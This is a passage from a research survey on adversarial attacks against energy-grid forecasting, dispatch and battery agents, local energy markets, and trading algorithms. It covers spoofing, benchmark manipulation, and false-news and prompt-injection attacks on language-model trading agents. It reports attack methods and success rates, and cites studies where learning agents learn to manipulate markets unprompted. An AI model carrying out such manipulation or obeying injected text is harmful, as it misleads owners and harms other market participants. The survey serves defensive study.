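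Neither study calculates a market price, and higher costs do not always mean higher prices. In FERC's example, three plants offer power at $50, $100 and $150, and the $50 plant can meet demand of up to 600 MW on its own. Suppose the operator has to schedule the $100 plant a day ahead, and that plant must produce at least 50 MW once it is on. The $150 plant can start within minutes. The table shows two forecasts that are each wrong by 70 MW, or a little over 10%.

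| | Forecast too high | Forecast too low |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | 660 MW | 590 MW |
| True demand | 590 MW | 660 MW |
| Output of the $50 plant | 540 MW | 600 MW |
| Output of the $100 plant | 50 MW | 0 MW |
| Output of the $150 plant | 0 MW | 60 MW |
| Extra cost per hour | $2,500 | $3,000 |
| Price with a true forecast | $50 | $100 |
| Price with the false forecast | $50 | $150 |

The two errors cost about the same, but only the low forecast distorts the price. The high forecast wastes money on an unneeded plant, while the next megawatt still comes from the $50 plant.

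The effect also depends on whose forecast the attacker corrupts. In the American markets described earlier, misleading only the operator would not change the day-ahead price, which depends on buyers' bids. If the attacker corrupted the forecast of a weather service that all the buyers used, and they together bid for 590 MW, the day-ahead price would be $50. A trader with 5 MW of virtual demand would buy at $50, sell back at $150 in real time, and gain $500 an hour.

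### Newer attacks on forecasts

Research since 2019 has examined how few inputs an attacker needs to change and how a false forecast affects those who rely on it. In an experiment that did not involve a market, Chao and colleagues changed only the weather inputs with the greatest influence on a demand forecast. They then traced the false forecast's effect on a plan to restore power after a blackout on a 123-node local grid. Some stages of the plan became impossible, either because there was too little power for the real demand or because the equipment could not change its output fast enough. A grid has little spare capacity during a restoration, so a forecast error that would normally only cost money can leave customers without power.

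In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attacked a model that forecasts electricity prices rather than demand. Factories that use a lot of electricity can save money by producing more when power is cheap, if they know when that will be. The researchers trained a neural network on German day-ahead prices from 2023 and 2024 and tested it on November 2024. Its inputs were forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, along with the previous day's prices.

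One of their attacks tries to turn the day's prices upside down, so that the factory buys at the most expensive times. If y is the original price forecast for an hour and μ is the day's average, the attacker aims for

ŷ = μ − 3(y − μ)

On a day with an average price of €80, the attacker tries to make a €100 hour look like €20 and a €60 hour look like €140. Limits on how much the attacker can change the inputs usually keep the forecast well short of that target. The attack leaves forecast solar output at zero during the night, because any other value would be easy to spot.

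When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, flexible factories kept about 90% of their savings over running at a constant rate. Larger changes did more harm, but their direction mattered more than their size. Forecast error alone is therefore a poor measure of the damage. If an attacker added €10 to the forecast for every hour, the forecast would be badly wrong, but a factory with a fixed daily target would keep the same schedule because the cheapest hours would still be the cheapest.

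The attacker in this experiment had full access to the model, which makes the 90% more reassuring. But the researchers' previous study found significant losses even when the attacker knew neither the forecasting model nor the scheduling model. In both studies, the factory bears the losses. The simulation takes the market price as given, so it cannot show what would happen if many factories moved their demand into the same expensive hour.

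### Learned substitutes for the operator's calculations

Operators use conventional software to calculate power flows and dispatch, and a neural network trained on past solutions can approximate the results faster. False data can mislead the conventional software, but its answer is correct for the grid those data describe. A neural network may also miscalculate the answer for the data it receives.

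Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, searched for inputs that cause large errors in a neural network. The network approximates the power-flow calculation, which works out the voltages and flows on a grid from its supply and demand. On a 14-node grid, changing the voltage at one node by 4% of its nominal value could be enough to push the neural network's error past the limit he set. The largest voltage errors were 8% of the nominal value.

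Parker's experiment involves neither dispatch nor prices. An operator could also catch such errors by putting the network's answer back into the power-flow equations, which is much quicker than solving them.

An attacker can also corrupt a model's training data, which is known as data poisoning. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality (2025)* describes tests on three models trained to replace a simplified dispatch calculation with line limits. The researchers checked whether the resulting dispatch was feasible, meaning within the grid's limits, and how close it came to the lowest possible cost.

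A dispatch can do well on both measures and still produce the wrong price. Suppose that in the two-node grid with the 80 MW line, a poisoned model dispatches 75 MW from the $20 plant and 25 MW from the $50 plant, instead of 80 MW and 20 MW. No line is overloaded and the cost rises by only $150 an hour, or about 6%. But the line now has 5 MW to spare, so an operator who sets prices by checking which lines are full would lower the price at node 2 from $50 to $20.

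Conventional dispatch software calculates prices together with how much each plant should generate. If a machine-learning model replaces that software and gives only the generation levels, the operator has to calculate prices another way, so a security test of the model should include that step.

Researchers are also designing power dispatch systems that use language models. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids (2026)*, a tutorial, cites several from 2025. In *GridMind (2025)*, a grid assistant, conventional software does the calculations. The language model interprets the request, runs the software and explains the results, and every number in its explanation must match a stored result.

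This prevents the assistant from making up a number, but it does not protect against false data. If someone falsified a line limit in the operator's stored data, the software would correctly calculate prices from the false limit, and the assistant would report them with a complete record of where they came from. Measurements of how corrupted data affect the dispatch or prices from such assistants are hard to find. A useful experiment would give an assistant true and false versions of the same data and compare the resulting prices, with and without a human who can question the answer.

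### Batteries that charge at the wrong time

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) describes an attack on an AI agent that controls a home battery. The agent had learned by trial and error when to charge and discharge the battery, based on 31 inputs such as the weather, the home's demand and the price of electricity. When the agent received true data, the home used 12% less electricity than it did without the agent.

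It was easy to change the agent's decisions but harder to make them harmful. Two attacks changed about 99% of its decisions but raised the ratio only to 0.91 and 0.93, because charging slightly more or less than planned makes little difference. In another attack, the researchers trained a second agent to find the worst decision at each step, then altered the inputs so that the first agent would make it. This raised the ratio to 3.27, but the attack would have been obvious because it changed the temperature readings by several degrees each time.

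Their new method has an intermediate aim, which is to make the battery charge when it should discharge, and the reverse. Against an agent that could choose any charging rate, it reversed 95.7% of the decisions and brought the ratio to 1.24, compared with 1.02 for a standard attack with the same limit on input changes. An agent that could choose only from 20 fixed rates was much harder to mislead, with a ratio of 0.96, and performed almost as well as the first agent on true data.

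The researchers then reduced the changes until a statistical test could no longer distinguish the false inputs from the true ones. Electricity use still rose by nearly 10% for the agent that could choose any rate. For the agent limited to fixed rates, the strongest attack that passed the test raised it by about 3%. The false inputs in the harder-to-detect attack still varied more from one reading to the next than real weather and demand do. A defender who compared consecutive readings might notice this, though the test had the advantage of knowing the true data.

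The battery in this simulation cannot change the price. One home battery would not affect a wholesale price, but thousands of batteries with the same software might. A battery that charges at 10 kW instead of discharging at 10 kW adds 20 kW to demand, so 1,000 of them would add 20 MW. In the two-node grid, that would raise demand at node 2 from 100 MW to 120 MW. If the line could carry 110 MW, it would fill up and the price at node 2 would rise from $20 to $50.

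That $50 would be the correct price for the demand on the grid at that moment, and every meter reading would be accurate. The price would still be distorted under the definition used here, because the demand came from corrupted input. *Cybersecurity Issues in Local Energy Markets* (Dabashi, Maleki and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Ospina, Fobes and Bent, which found that coordinated control of internet-connected devices could change locational prices and let the attacker profit through energy storage. In that attack, the attacker takes over the devices directly. Misleading the agents that control the devices could have a similar effect, but the attacker would have to corrupt the inputs of many agents at once.

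### Local energy markets

In a local energy market, homes and businesses trade electricity with their neighbours, often through software that acts for them. These markets are small. In a trial in Cornwall, in south-west England, more than 200 homes and businesses traded 310 MWh between 2017 and 2020. The small size gives each participant more influence over the outcome, and home devices tend to be less secure than a large power company's equipment.

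*VAE-GAN Based Price Manipulation in Coordinated Local Energy Markets* (Mukherjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets with 20 and 100 households, each with an agent that learned when to buy, sell or do nothing. The utility manipulated these agents by sending them prices from a generative model trained to imitate real ones. The utility showed buyers prices above the true level and sellers prices below it. The table shows the average result per household over 48 hours, where a negative figure means that households paid more than they earned.

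| Household has | 20 households: true prices | 20 households: false prices | 100 households: true prices | 100 households: false prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither solar nor battery | −€14.08 | −€27.87 | −€14.28 | −€28.22 |
| Battery only | −€5.40 | −€13.31 | €0.69 | −€7.51 |
| Solar only | €3.29 | €1.06 | €8.03 | €7.08 |
| Solar and battery | €3.04 | €0.64 | €8.01 | €6.99 |

Households with neither solar panels nor a battery lost the most, and their costs almost doubled. Their agents behaved the same with true and false prices, since they had nothing to sell and nowhere to store power. The utility overcharged them, and it could have done the same to a household with no AI. Agents with a battery changed their behaviour. Those with a small battery and no solar panels did nothing 7.7% of the time under false prices, compared with 4.0% under true prices.

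The size of the losses also depends on the researchers' settings. They added a random amount, usually positive, to the generated price. This raises what buyers pay, but it makes the generated price less likely to fall below the true price when a household sells, which may partly explain why households with solar panels lost so little.

The study measures households' losses and cannot show an effect on a market price, because this market has no clearing price. Households share any surplus in proportion to demand and trade the rest with the utility. The utility also knows each household's demand, solar output and approach to storage, which is much more than an outside attacker would usually know.

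Dabashi and colleagues calculate local prices on a 69-node grid with electric cars, solar panels and batteries. The market operator sends out prices, each participant replies with the demand that suits it best at those prices, and they repeat this until prices and demand stop changing. The participants solve a standard optimisation problem rather than learning from experience.

When dishonest participants overstated their power needs by 30% to 50%, prices at the most affected nodes rose by 1.86% to 3.13%. The effect depended on where the false claims came from, and three nodes were especially sensitive.

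In a separate scenario, an outsider altered the prices in transit to the participants, and demand changed at the two nodes for which the researchers show results. They suggest that an attacker could make one hour look cheap and the others expensive, drawing flexible demand into that hour until lines became congested and the true price rose. They did not simulate this, and their model leaves out the wholesale market, where extra supply could reduce the effect or higher prices could add to it.

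Someone who claims to need 50% more electricity than they use may be caught when the bill arrives, because the meter shows what they actually used. Barreto and Koutsoukos (2019), in *Attacks on Electricity Markets*, studied an attack that avoids this problem by changing the price in a bid and leaving the quantity alone. The attacker is a generator that breaks into devices such as air conditioners, which bid automatically for their owners. It adds the following amount to the price in each bid:

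(λ − 1) × expected market price

The number λ sets the strength of the attack, and λ = 1 means no attack. With λ = 1.5 and an expected price of $50, the attacker adds $25 to a bid. An air conditioner whose owner would pay at most $40 now bids $65 and buys power the owner did not want at that price. The extra demand brings in more expensive supply, which raises the price for everyone. Raising a bid that was already above the market price has no effect, because that buyer would have bought the power anyway.

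The researchers tested the attack in a detailed simulation of a local grid with 118 homes and businesses, using summer weather from Nashville. The attack raised both the price and the amount of power sold, and buyers lost more than the generator gained. The attacker needed only an expected price, which could be obtained from recent prices, and no knowledge of the grid's layout.

Their defence estimates how much of the demand is false, then lowers enough of the highest bids to remove that amount. Suppose 100 buyers each bid for 1 MW and the market accepts 70 of the bids. If the operator knows that the attacker has altered 40 bids at random, it can estimate the true demand at the market price as

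(100 × 70 − 40 × 100) / (100 − 40) = 50 MW

The operator would then lower 20 of the highest bids. But it has to know how many bids the attacker altered. If it guesses 20, it estimates true demand at 62.5 MW and removes too little. If it guesses 60, it estimates true demand at 25 MW and removes 45 MW, although only 20 MW is false. In the researchers' simulation, the defence also worked better when the operator guessed too low than when it guessed too high.

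Even with the right number, the defence lowers the highest bids whether or not they are false, so it can take power away from honest buyers who need it most. Dabashi and colleagues recommend authenticating the messages that participants send to the market. That would make it harder for an outsider to alter bids in transit, but would not stop a participant from lying or an attacker from bidding through a device they had taken over.

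## Attacks on trading algorithms that read prices and orders

Anyone with a trading account can place an order on a stock exchange, and the order soon appears in the data that other traders' programs read. An attacker therefore doesn't have to break into a system to change that data, as they would to alter a meter reading or a smart device's bid. Authentication doesn't help, because the sender is who they claim to be.

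An attacker who places a misleading order risks losing money, because the order is a binding offer until it is cancelled. Suppose an attacker who wants a share price to rise places a buy order for 5,000 shares at $9.99. A large seller may fill the order before the attacker cancels it, leaving the attacker with $49,950 of unwanted shares and a $200 loss if the price then falls to $9.95. The attacker also cannot show the order only to the targeted program, because the rest of the market sees it too.

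### Fooling a price forecast

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) tested how few orders it takes to change a price forecast. Their forecasting models reduce the order book to one number, the average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. If buyers bid for 1,000 shares at $10.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $10.02, the average is $10.01. Another buy order for 1,000 shares at $10.00 lowers it to about $10.007, which changes the forecaster's input even though nobody has traded and the best prices are the same.

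The researchers used Nasdaq data from September and October 2019 for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. They trained a linear model and two kinds of neural network to predict from one minute of these averages whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. That advantage is small, but according to the paper, even profitable models usually beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points.

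The attack used the same kind of sensitivity calculation as the attacks on demand forecasts to choose which orders to add to the recorded book. For Ford, the accuracy of the standard neural network fell from 36.6% to 7.2%. The added orders were worth about $24,000 on average and made up 0.4% of the shares in the book. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered the accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Nvidia was harder to attack. Its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded, so adding shares changed the average in larger steps.

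This attacker knew the model and could see the whole minute of data before choosing the first order. In a more realistic version, the researchers used past data to calculate a fixed sequence of orders that would push the forecast in a chosen direction, then tried it on new data and on models it was not designed for. For Ford, this worked on 9.5% to 40.5% of the forecasts that had been correct, using orders that made up about 1% of the book. Some of the sequences resembled spoofing, although nobody had programmed that in.

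The attacks cost less than $1 each on average, before fees. Few of the added orders traded within a minute, and those that did made money about as often as they lost it. A single attack could still lose a large amount if an order traded just before the price moved the wrong way. Because the test used recorded market data, other traders could not respond to the added orders, so the attack changed the victim's forecast but not the market price.

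In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who alters price data on its way to a trading program, without placing any orders. The attacker must intercept the connection between the program and its broker, or control the broker. The targets were three neural networks that read 25 minutes of share prices for large American companies and predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. On unaltered data, they were right about two thirds of the time.

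Prices move too quickly for the attacker to calculate new changes for each moment. The researchers therefore calculated one set of small changes from three trading days in early January 2018 and added it to prices from the next six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or 3.6 cents on a typical $141 share. The networks then predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, although the price rose in only half of the test cases. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

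Changes designed for one network also worked on the other two, with success rates of 93% to 95% for IBM and Apple. The researchers attributed this to the data-preparation code that all three networks shared. That code turns prices into recent returns and trends, which may be why changes of a few cents were enough. Traders who build on the same open-source software could similarly share a weakness.

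Retraining a network on altered data reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to about 70%, but also reduced the network's accuracy on true data from almost 70% to just under 60%. A simpler defence is to buy prices from several brokers and discard any that don't match. This costs money, and untampered feeds can differ slightly because of delays. It also would not protect against misleading orders, which look the same in every feed.

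Nehemya and colleagues suggest that several misled programs could together move the market, but they did not test this. Their experiment ends with the forecast, so no one trades and the market price never changes.

### Trading against a learning agent

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) tested an attacker that was itself an AI agent and traded on a simulated exchange that reacted to its orders. The victims were three agents that had learned to trade by trial and error: a simple one, one that combined three learning methods, and one from an industrial partner. The attacker started with the same budget as its victim and earned rewards for protecting its own assets and for changing the victim's decisions.

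The attacker had no access to the victim's code, but it could see each of the victim's decisions. Its reward also depended on how far the victim's probability of choosing an action had shifted, which a rival on a real exchange would not normally know. The table gives the range of average results across three simulated markets.

| Victim | Fall in victim's returns | Attacker's own loss | Share of victim's losses from trades with the attacker |
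|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 83–95% | 14–20% | 12–18% |
| Combined agent | 74–75% | 21–29% | 14–15% |
| Industrial agent | 64–71% | 38–43% | 10–14% |

Most of the victims' losses came from trades with traders other than the attacker, which suggests that the attacker's orders misled the victims into trading badly. But the paper does not report how far the market price moved, so some of the losses may have come from price changes that would have hurt any trader with the same position.

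The paper also compares the first two columns of its results and claims that the attacker loses much less than the victim. But as the paper describes them, the victim's loss is a share of its returns, while the attacker's is a share of its starting budget. If both start with $100,000 and the victim would have earned $2,000, an 85% fall in returns costs the victim $1,700. A 16% loss of budget costs the attacker $16,000, so this attacker would need some other way to profit.

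All three experiments used models that researchers built or borrowed as test cases between 2020 and 2023, so their success rates are not estimates for the systems that trading firms use in 2026.

### Spoofing that moves a simulated price

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether false orders can move a price. This requires a market in which other traders respond, so the study simulates one with two kinds of trader. One kind ignores the order book and relies on its own estimate of the security's value. The other uses its own estimate too, but also learns from the book which prices other traders are likely to accept.

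Without a spoofer, traders gained by learning from the order book, and their doing so brought prices closer to the security's underlying value. But it also allowed a spoofer to push the price in a chosen direction. When traders could adapt to the spoofer, fewer of them used the order book, but some still did because it remained worthwhile. The spoofer could then keep manipulating the price, and the other traders' combined gains fell.

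A trading agent that ignored the order book would be immune to false orders but would lose useful information. Wang and colleagues studied a compromise in which the exchange hides the orders closest to the best prices, making it harder to place a convincing false order. In their simulations, this helped under some market conditions. Spoofers who placed test orders to discover the hidden prices spent more than they gained. The researchers also tested traders that ignored the parts of the book where false orders were most likely.

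The price changes in such simulations can be small. Wang and Wellman's 2020 study, *Market Manipulation*, shows two runs of a simulated market that differ only in whether the manipulator places false orders. In both runs, the manipulator bought a share at 99,908. It sold the share at 100,044 without false orders and at 100,102 with them, so spoofing raised the sale price by about 0.06%.

They mainly studied what happens when a spoofer tries to avoid detection. They trained one program to detect spoofing and another to disguise the spoofer's orders as those of a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell. Whenever a disguise worked, they retrained the detector on the disguised orders, and the second program produced a new disguise. In the table, the price effect of the original spoofing is set to 1. The third column shows how often orders traded per visit to the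 market during the manipulation.

| Strategy | Price effect | Trades per visit | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trades without false orders | 0 | 0 | 324 |
| Original spoofing | 1 | 0 | 411 |
| First disguise | 0.50 | 0.14 | 362 |
| Second disguise | 0.30 | 0.26 | 310 |
| Third disguise | 0.22 | 0.59 | 303 |
| Honest market maker | 0.15 | 0.85 | 121 |

Each disguise fooled the existing detector more than 99% of the time, but each had less effect on the price than the one before. By the second disguise, the spoofer earned no more than it would have without false orders. The third had little more effect on the price than the honest market maker. A market maker places orders on both sides of the book and expects many of them to trade, so a spoofer who copies this sends a weaker signal and takes on more unwanted trades.

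The retrained detectors caught every disguised order stream of the kind they had just been trained on, but a regulator could not count on the same result. Wang and Wellman used simulated orders that they labelled themselves, because real examples of spoofing are scarce. They also tested only one type of disguise. Their results are stronger evidence that hiding is costly for a spoofer than that detectors will reliably catch spoofers.

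In simulations by Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), spoofing was much less profitable and harmed other traders less in high-liquidity markets, where traders can buy or sell large amounts without moving the price much. Thinly traded securities are therefore likely to be easier targets.

### Losing on the trades and gaining elsewhere

A manipulator can lose money in one market and still profit overall if the resulting price earns them more elsewhere. Financial benchmarks, which are published estimates of a market value or interest rate, create this opportunity because other contracts use them. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman point out in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* that the data behind benchmarks often come from parties with a reason to manipulate the result.

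Suppose a benchmark is the average price at which a share trades during one minute, and a trader holds a contract that pays $10,000 for every cent the benchmark rises. The trader buys 20,000 shares for 3 cents more than each is worth, losing $600. If this raises the benchmark by one cent, the trader makes a net profit of $9,400. The virtual bids in the two-node grid worked similarly.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a market with a manipulator that learned by trial and error. The manipulator earned less from its trades than it would have without manipulation, but gained significantly more from the benchmark. A supervisor who looked only at its trades might therefore mistake it for an unsuccessful trader. The traders' combined gains in the market fell, and anyone outside the market who held the opposite position on the benchmark would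 also lose.

An algorithm may also learn to manipulate an order book when it has no benchmark to profit from and nobody has instructed it to. *Spoofing and Manipulating* (2024) analyses a trading model in which no single action is manipulative, but a particular sequence of actions is. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas argue in the paper that their results apply to any learning algorithm and that conditions on Nasdaq make learned manipulation likely. The American law quoted by Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) defines spoofing by the "intent to cancel" an order before it trades. An algorithm could affect the price as a spoofer does without any person having that intent.

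### How easily a real order book can be spoofed

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, used recorded orders from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, rather than simulated markets. They trained a small neural network to predict how the price of bitcoin or ether would move in the second after a new order. The predicted effect was largest for big orders close to the best price. Bitcoin orders also affected the predicted price of ether, more clearly than ether orders affected that of bitcoin.

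They then calculated whether each order would have been profitable for a spoofer. Take a spoofer who wants to sell and places a large false buy order to attract buyers. In simplified form, the calculation is

expected gain = (increase in the chance of a sale × saving from that sale) − (chance that the false order trades × loss if it does)

The spoofer saves money by selling at the asking price instead of accepting a lower price and paying a fee to sell at once. Suppose this saves $6 and the false order raises the chance of a sale at the asking price from 50% to 60%, for an average gain of $0.60. If the false order has a 0.1% chance of trading and would then lose $50, the expected loss is $0.05. Placing the false order closer to the best price might raise the chance of a sale to 65% and increase the average gain to $0.90. But if the false order then has a 2% chance of trading, the expected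 loss is $1, and the spoofer loses $0.10 on average.

Fabre and Challet applied the full version to more than 88 million orders from four days in December. (The paper gives the year as 2022 in one place and 2024 in others.) Of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, 31% could have been used to spoof the market profitably.

This does not mean that 31% of large orders were spoofing, because the data do not identify traders, and an honest order gets the same label as a false one of the same size in the same place. The calculation also counts any expected gain above zero as a profit, and it assumes that the spoofer wants to sell only $100 worth, on which the avoided fee is 5 cents. An order far from the best price has almost no chance of trading within a second, so even a tiny effect on the price can be enough for it to get the label.

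Prices did move more after flagged orders than after other large orders, but the moves were still very small. In the second after a large flagged order, the price moved in the spoofer's favour by an average of $1.50 per $100,000, compared with $0.50 after other large orders. The model checks each order in less than 100 microseconds, so an exchange could use it to choose which orders to investigate. To show intent, the exchange would still need to know who placed the order and what else that person traded.

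### False orders compared with false meter readings

Once an attacker controls the necessary meters, sending false readings costs nothing, whether they add 20 MW or 200 MW. No one can accept a meter reading and make the attacker deliver on it, so the attacker takes a market risk only on the virtual bids used to profit from the false price. Each false order, by contrast, exposes the attacker to a possible loss that grows with the size of the order.

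Disguise also reduces a spoofer's effect more than that of an attacker who sends false readings. Wang and Wellman's spoofer lost half of its effect on the price with the first disguise, while false readings that pass the bad-data test can still shift the operator's estimate by the full amount.

False readings that make a transmission line look full can also change the price directly, through the clearing calculation, without any trader reacting. A false order that does not trade, by contrast, moves the price only if other traders react to it. Traders who recognise the mistake can then profit by trading the other way, which pushes the price back.

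The main advantage of false orders is that they do not require a break-in. The attack on price feeds by Nehemya and colleagues is closer to meter tampering, since it requires a break-in or a dishonest broker but costs nothing for each false price. The misled program would still have to place real orders to move the market, and its owner would bear the risk of those trades.

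## Experiments on language-model trading agents given false news or records

A language-model trading agent reads text as well as prices. Its owner might instruct it to follow the market trend, take account of the news, and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Anyone who can get a sentence into that news may be able to change the decision without placing an order or breaking into a data feed. Earlier models that predict share prices had the same weakness. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how changing a word or two in a quoted tweet could mislead them.

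Prompt injection hides a command in text the agent reads, such as an order to ignore the trading rules and sell everything. It works only if the command overrides the owner's instructions. False-news injection reports an invented event, such as the arrest of a company's chief executive, and the owner has already instructed the agent to act on such news. A defence that looks for text resembling a command would not flag the report, because it contains no command.

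### False news compared with hidden commands

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) compared the two kinds of attack across about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 American stocks. Their attacker can only make public posts and does not know the agent's model or instructions.

The agent makes each decision with a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. It receives the share price, technical indicators, its current position and the news, and returns an action and a number of shares. The researchers recorded its decision on ordinary news, then added the attacker's text and ran the agent again. The attack success rate is the fraction of runs in which the action or the number of shares changed. When the researchers repeated the agent's decision 150 times without added text, it never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

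In the main test, the researchers used 25 false texts, five for each of five techniques, and 20 hidden commands. They ran each text ten times on every stock.

| Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Invented fact | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claim about market mood | 50.7% |
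| All false news | 61.7% |
| All prompt injection | 13.8% |

The 14% for prompt injection is not an upper limit. Nobody had tuned the commands to this agent, and a quarter of them were attempts to misuse tools it does not have. Without those, the average is 16%. The researchers also put every added text in a block marked as adversarial. They later found that false news worked better on some models without the marker, but they did not repeat that test with hidden commands.

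Two of the invented facts, the chief executive's arrest and the finance chief's resignation after admitting to inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every run. With only 15 stocks, this result is still compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. On three of the stocks, adding as many as 240 other headlines to the feed made no difference, but these were general market news and none contradicted the false report.

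A second set of texts imitated news about seven types of event. False regulatory and legal news succeeded 67% of the time and false news about company leadership or insider trading 64%, while general stories about a stock's momentum or decline succeeded only 26% of the time. When a decision changed, it moved in the direction the attacker wanted in 87% of cases. The attacker has to name the right company, because false news about a different company succeeded only 7% of the time.

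These rates apply to short, dramatic claims, and real news can have much less effect. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) compared agents with and without access to headlines. Those with headlines sold 31.4% of the stocks that had bad news, and those without sold 31.2%. In paired runs, headlines raised the rate by 1.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Share prices already reflected the bad news, so the headlines added little. In Wang and Saxena's experiment, by contrast, the false report arrived before any price change.

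The wording of a false report also affects its success. In one test, the researchers edited the report of the arrest to remove the words that named a source or suggested urgency. The success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the report still claimed that the chief executive was under arrest. Describing events as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. This suggests that the agent responds more to the style of breaking news than to its content, and the researchers cite similar findings for agents that set prices. But the fall to 0% comes from one stock and five runs of each version. One of the removed phrases also mentioned a halt in trading, which is arguably a fact and not just a sign of credibility.

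### What the agent was already planning to do

The panel of invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to hold, but only 12% when it was about to buy. Wang and Saxena argue that the panel could not overturn a purchase that the real indicators supported. However, the example panel in their paper recommends buying, so a simpler explanation is that an agent about to buy had no reason to change its mind. If the other panels were similar, the 12% is weak evidence that the agent resisted the attack.

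In the main test, false bad news counts as a successful attack if it switches an agent from "hold" to "sell", even though the agent may have nothing to sell. The agents started with no shares, and their instructions describe selling as a way to close an existing position. When the researchers replayed two months of trading, repeated false reports of an arrest at Microsoft did not change the agent's final balance.

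False good news changed more decisions than false bad news in every matching pair the researchers tested. For example, a false report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions, while a false report of weak earnings changed 22%. The reason may be that good news can prompt a real purchase.

The owner's instructions also affect how often the attack succeeds. In a smaller test on five stocks, telling the agent to trade only when it had high confidence cut the average success rate from 70% to 28%. The rate fell to zero on the three stocks where the agent would otherwise have held, but stayed at 70% on the two where it was about to buy.

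### Larger models and groups of agents

Wang and Saxena repeated five of their strongest attacks on GPT-4o, a larger model. Invented indicators and false agreement between sources no longer worked at all, probably because GPT-4o compared them with the real indicators in its input. The two invented facts still succeeded 93% of the time, since nothing in the input contradicted them.

GPT-5, a 2025 model that reasons before answering, changed its decision in response to 43% of the invented facts. Invented indicators succeeded against it 60% of the time, more often than against GPT-4o, so the attacks had almost the same average success rate against both models. The invented facts never changed GPT-5's decisions on the two stocks where it had no position. It may have rejected the reports as false, or it may have treated them as true but had nothing to sell.

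The researchers also tried false news without the adversarial marker, placed at the top of the feed like any other headline. The 12 texts that had worked best on the original agent changed between 46% and 72% of decisions across four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of decisions changed rose from 0% with the marker to 46% without it, so a safety test that labels its attacks can make a vulnerable model look immune.

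Another possible defence is to divide the work among several agents. The researchers tested three arrangements on eight stocks, with one text for each of the five techniques:

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Success rate of the invented fact |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 100% |
| News analyst, then risk reviewer, then trader | 28% | 12% |
| Three analysts report to an aggregator, which advises a trader | 9% | 12% |
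| Three analysts debate for two rounds, then a trader decides | 74% | 100% |

The debate did not help because the analysts repeated the false story to one another until it looked like a consensus. In the hierarchy, the aggregator weighed the story against the other analysts' reports and gave the trader a cautious summary. The false story still appeared in at least one analyst's or reviewer's output in every run, but the trader usually did not act on it.

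The 9% does not mean that the hierarchy can tell false news from true. It would ignore a true report of an arrest just as often if the wording and the rest of the input were the same. A real arrest would probably also lower the share price, though, and the analyst who studies prices could notice that. The researchers did not test the hierarchy on genuine breaking news. They checked that it traded as often as the single agent on ordinary news, but each made only one trade across the eight stocks.

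They also used attacks they had written for a single agent. An attacker who knew how the agents were organized could target the weakest one. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* takes this approach, designing a separate attack for each of four roles: analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager.

### Why a text filter is not enough

Suppose 100 reports of executives' arrests appear over several years, all in the usual style of breaking news, and ten are false. A filter that reads only the text cannot tell which ten. If it blocks 80% of reports in this style, it stops about eight false ones and 72 true ones. Making the filter stricter or more lenient raises or lowers both numbers together. Removing the named sources and urgent wording would not help, because true reports contain them too.

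To do better, the agent needs information from outside the text. Wang and Saxena suggest checking a claim's provenance, or where it came from. If a post says a company has announced a resignation, the agent could look for the official filing before it trades. This would keep the agent from trading on a company announcement invented by an anonymous account, but it would also delay trades on a true story that broke before the filing.

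A confirmed source can still be wrong. When hackers posted a hoax from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, a check would have shown that the account was genuine. The agent could therefore also look for a second report from a separate source. In the main test, claims that several sources agreed worked 62% of the time, even though one attacker had written all of them.

An owner could also limit how much the agent trades on any unconfirmed report. If the limit is 5% of a $20,000 account, a false report can cause at most a $1,000 trade, even if the agent believes it. But the agent would also earn less from true news that it reads before it is confirmed. Wang and Saxena propose limits like this and checks on sources, but of their proposals they tested only the hierarchical arrangement.

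### Altered headlines

A text filter can work when the attacker leaves traces in the text. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered real headlines in ways that a human reader would not see. In one attack, they replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, so that the trading system could not match the headline to the company. In the other, they mentioned losses and layoffs in hidden web-page text that the language model still read.

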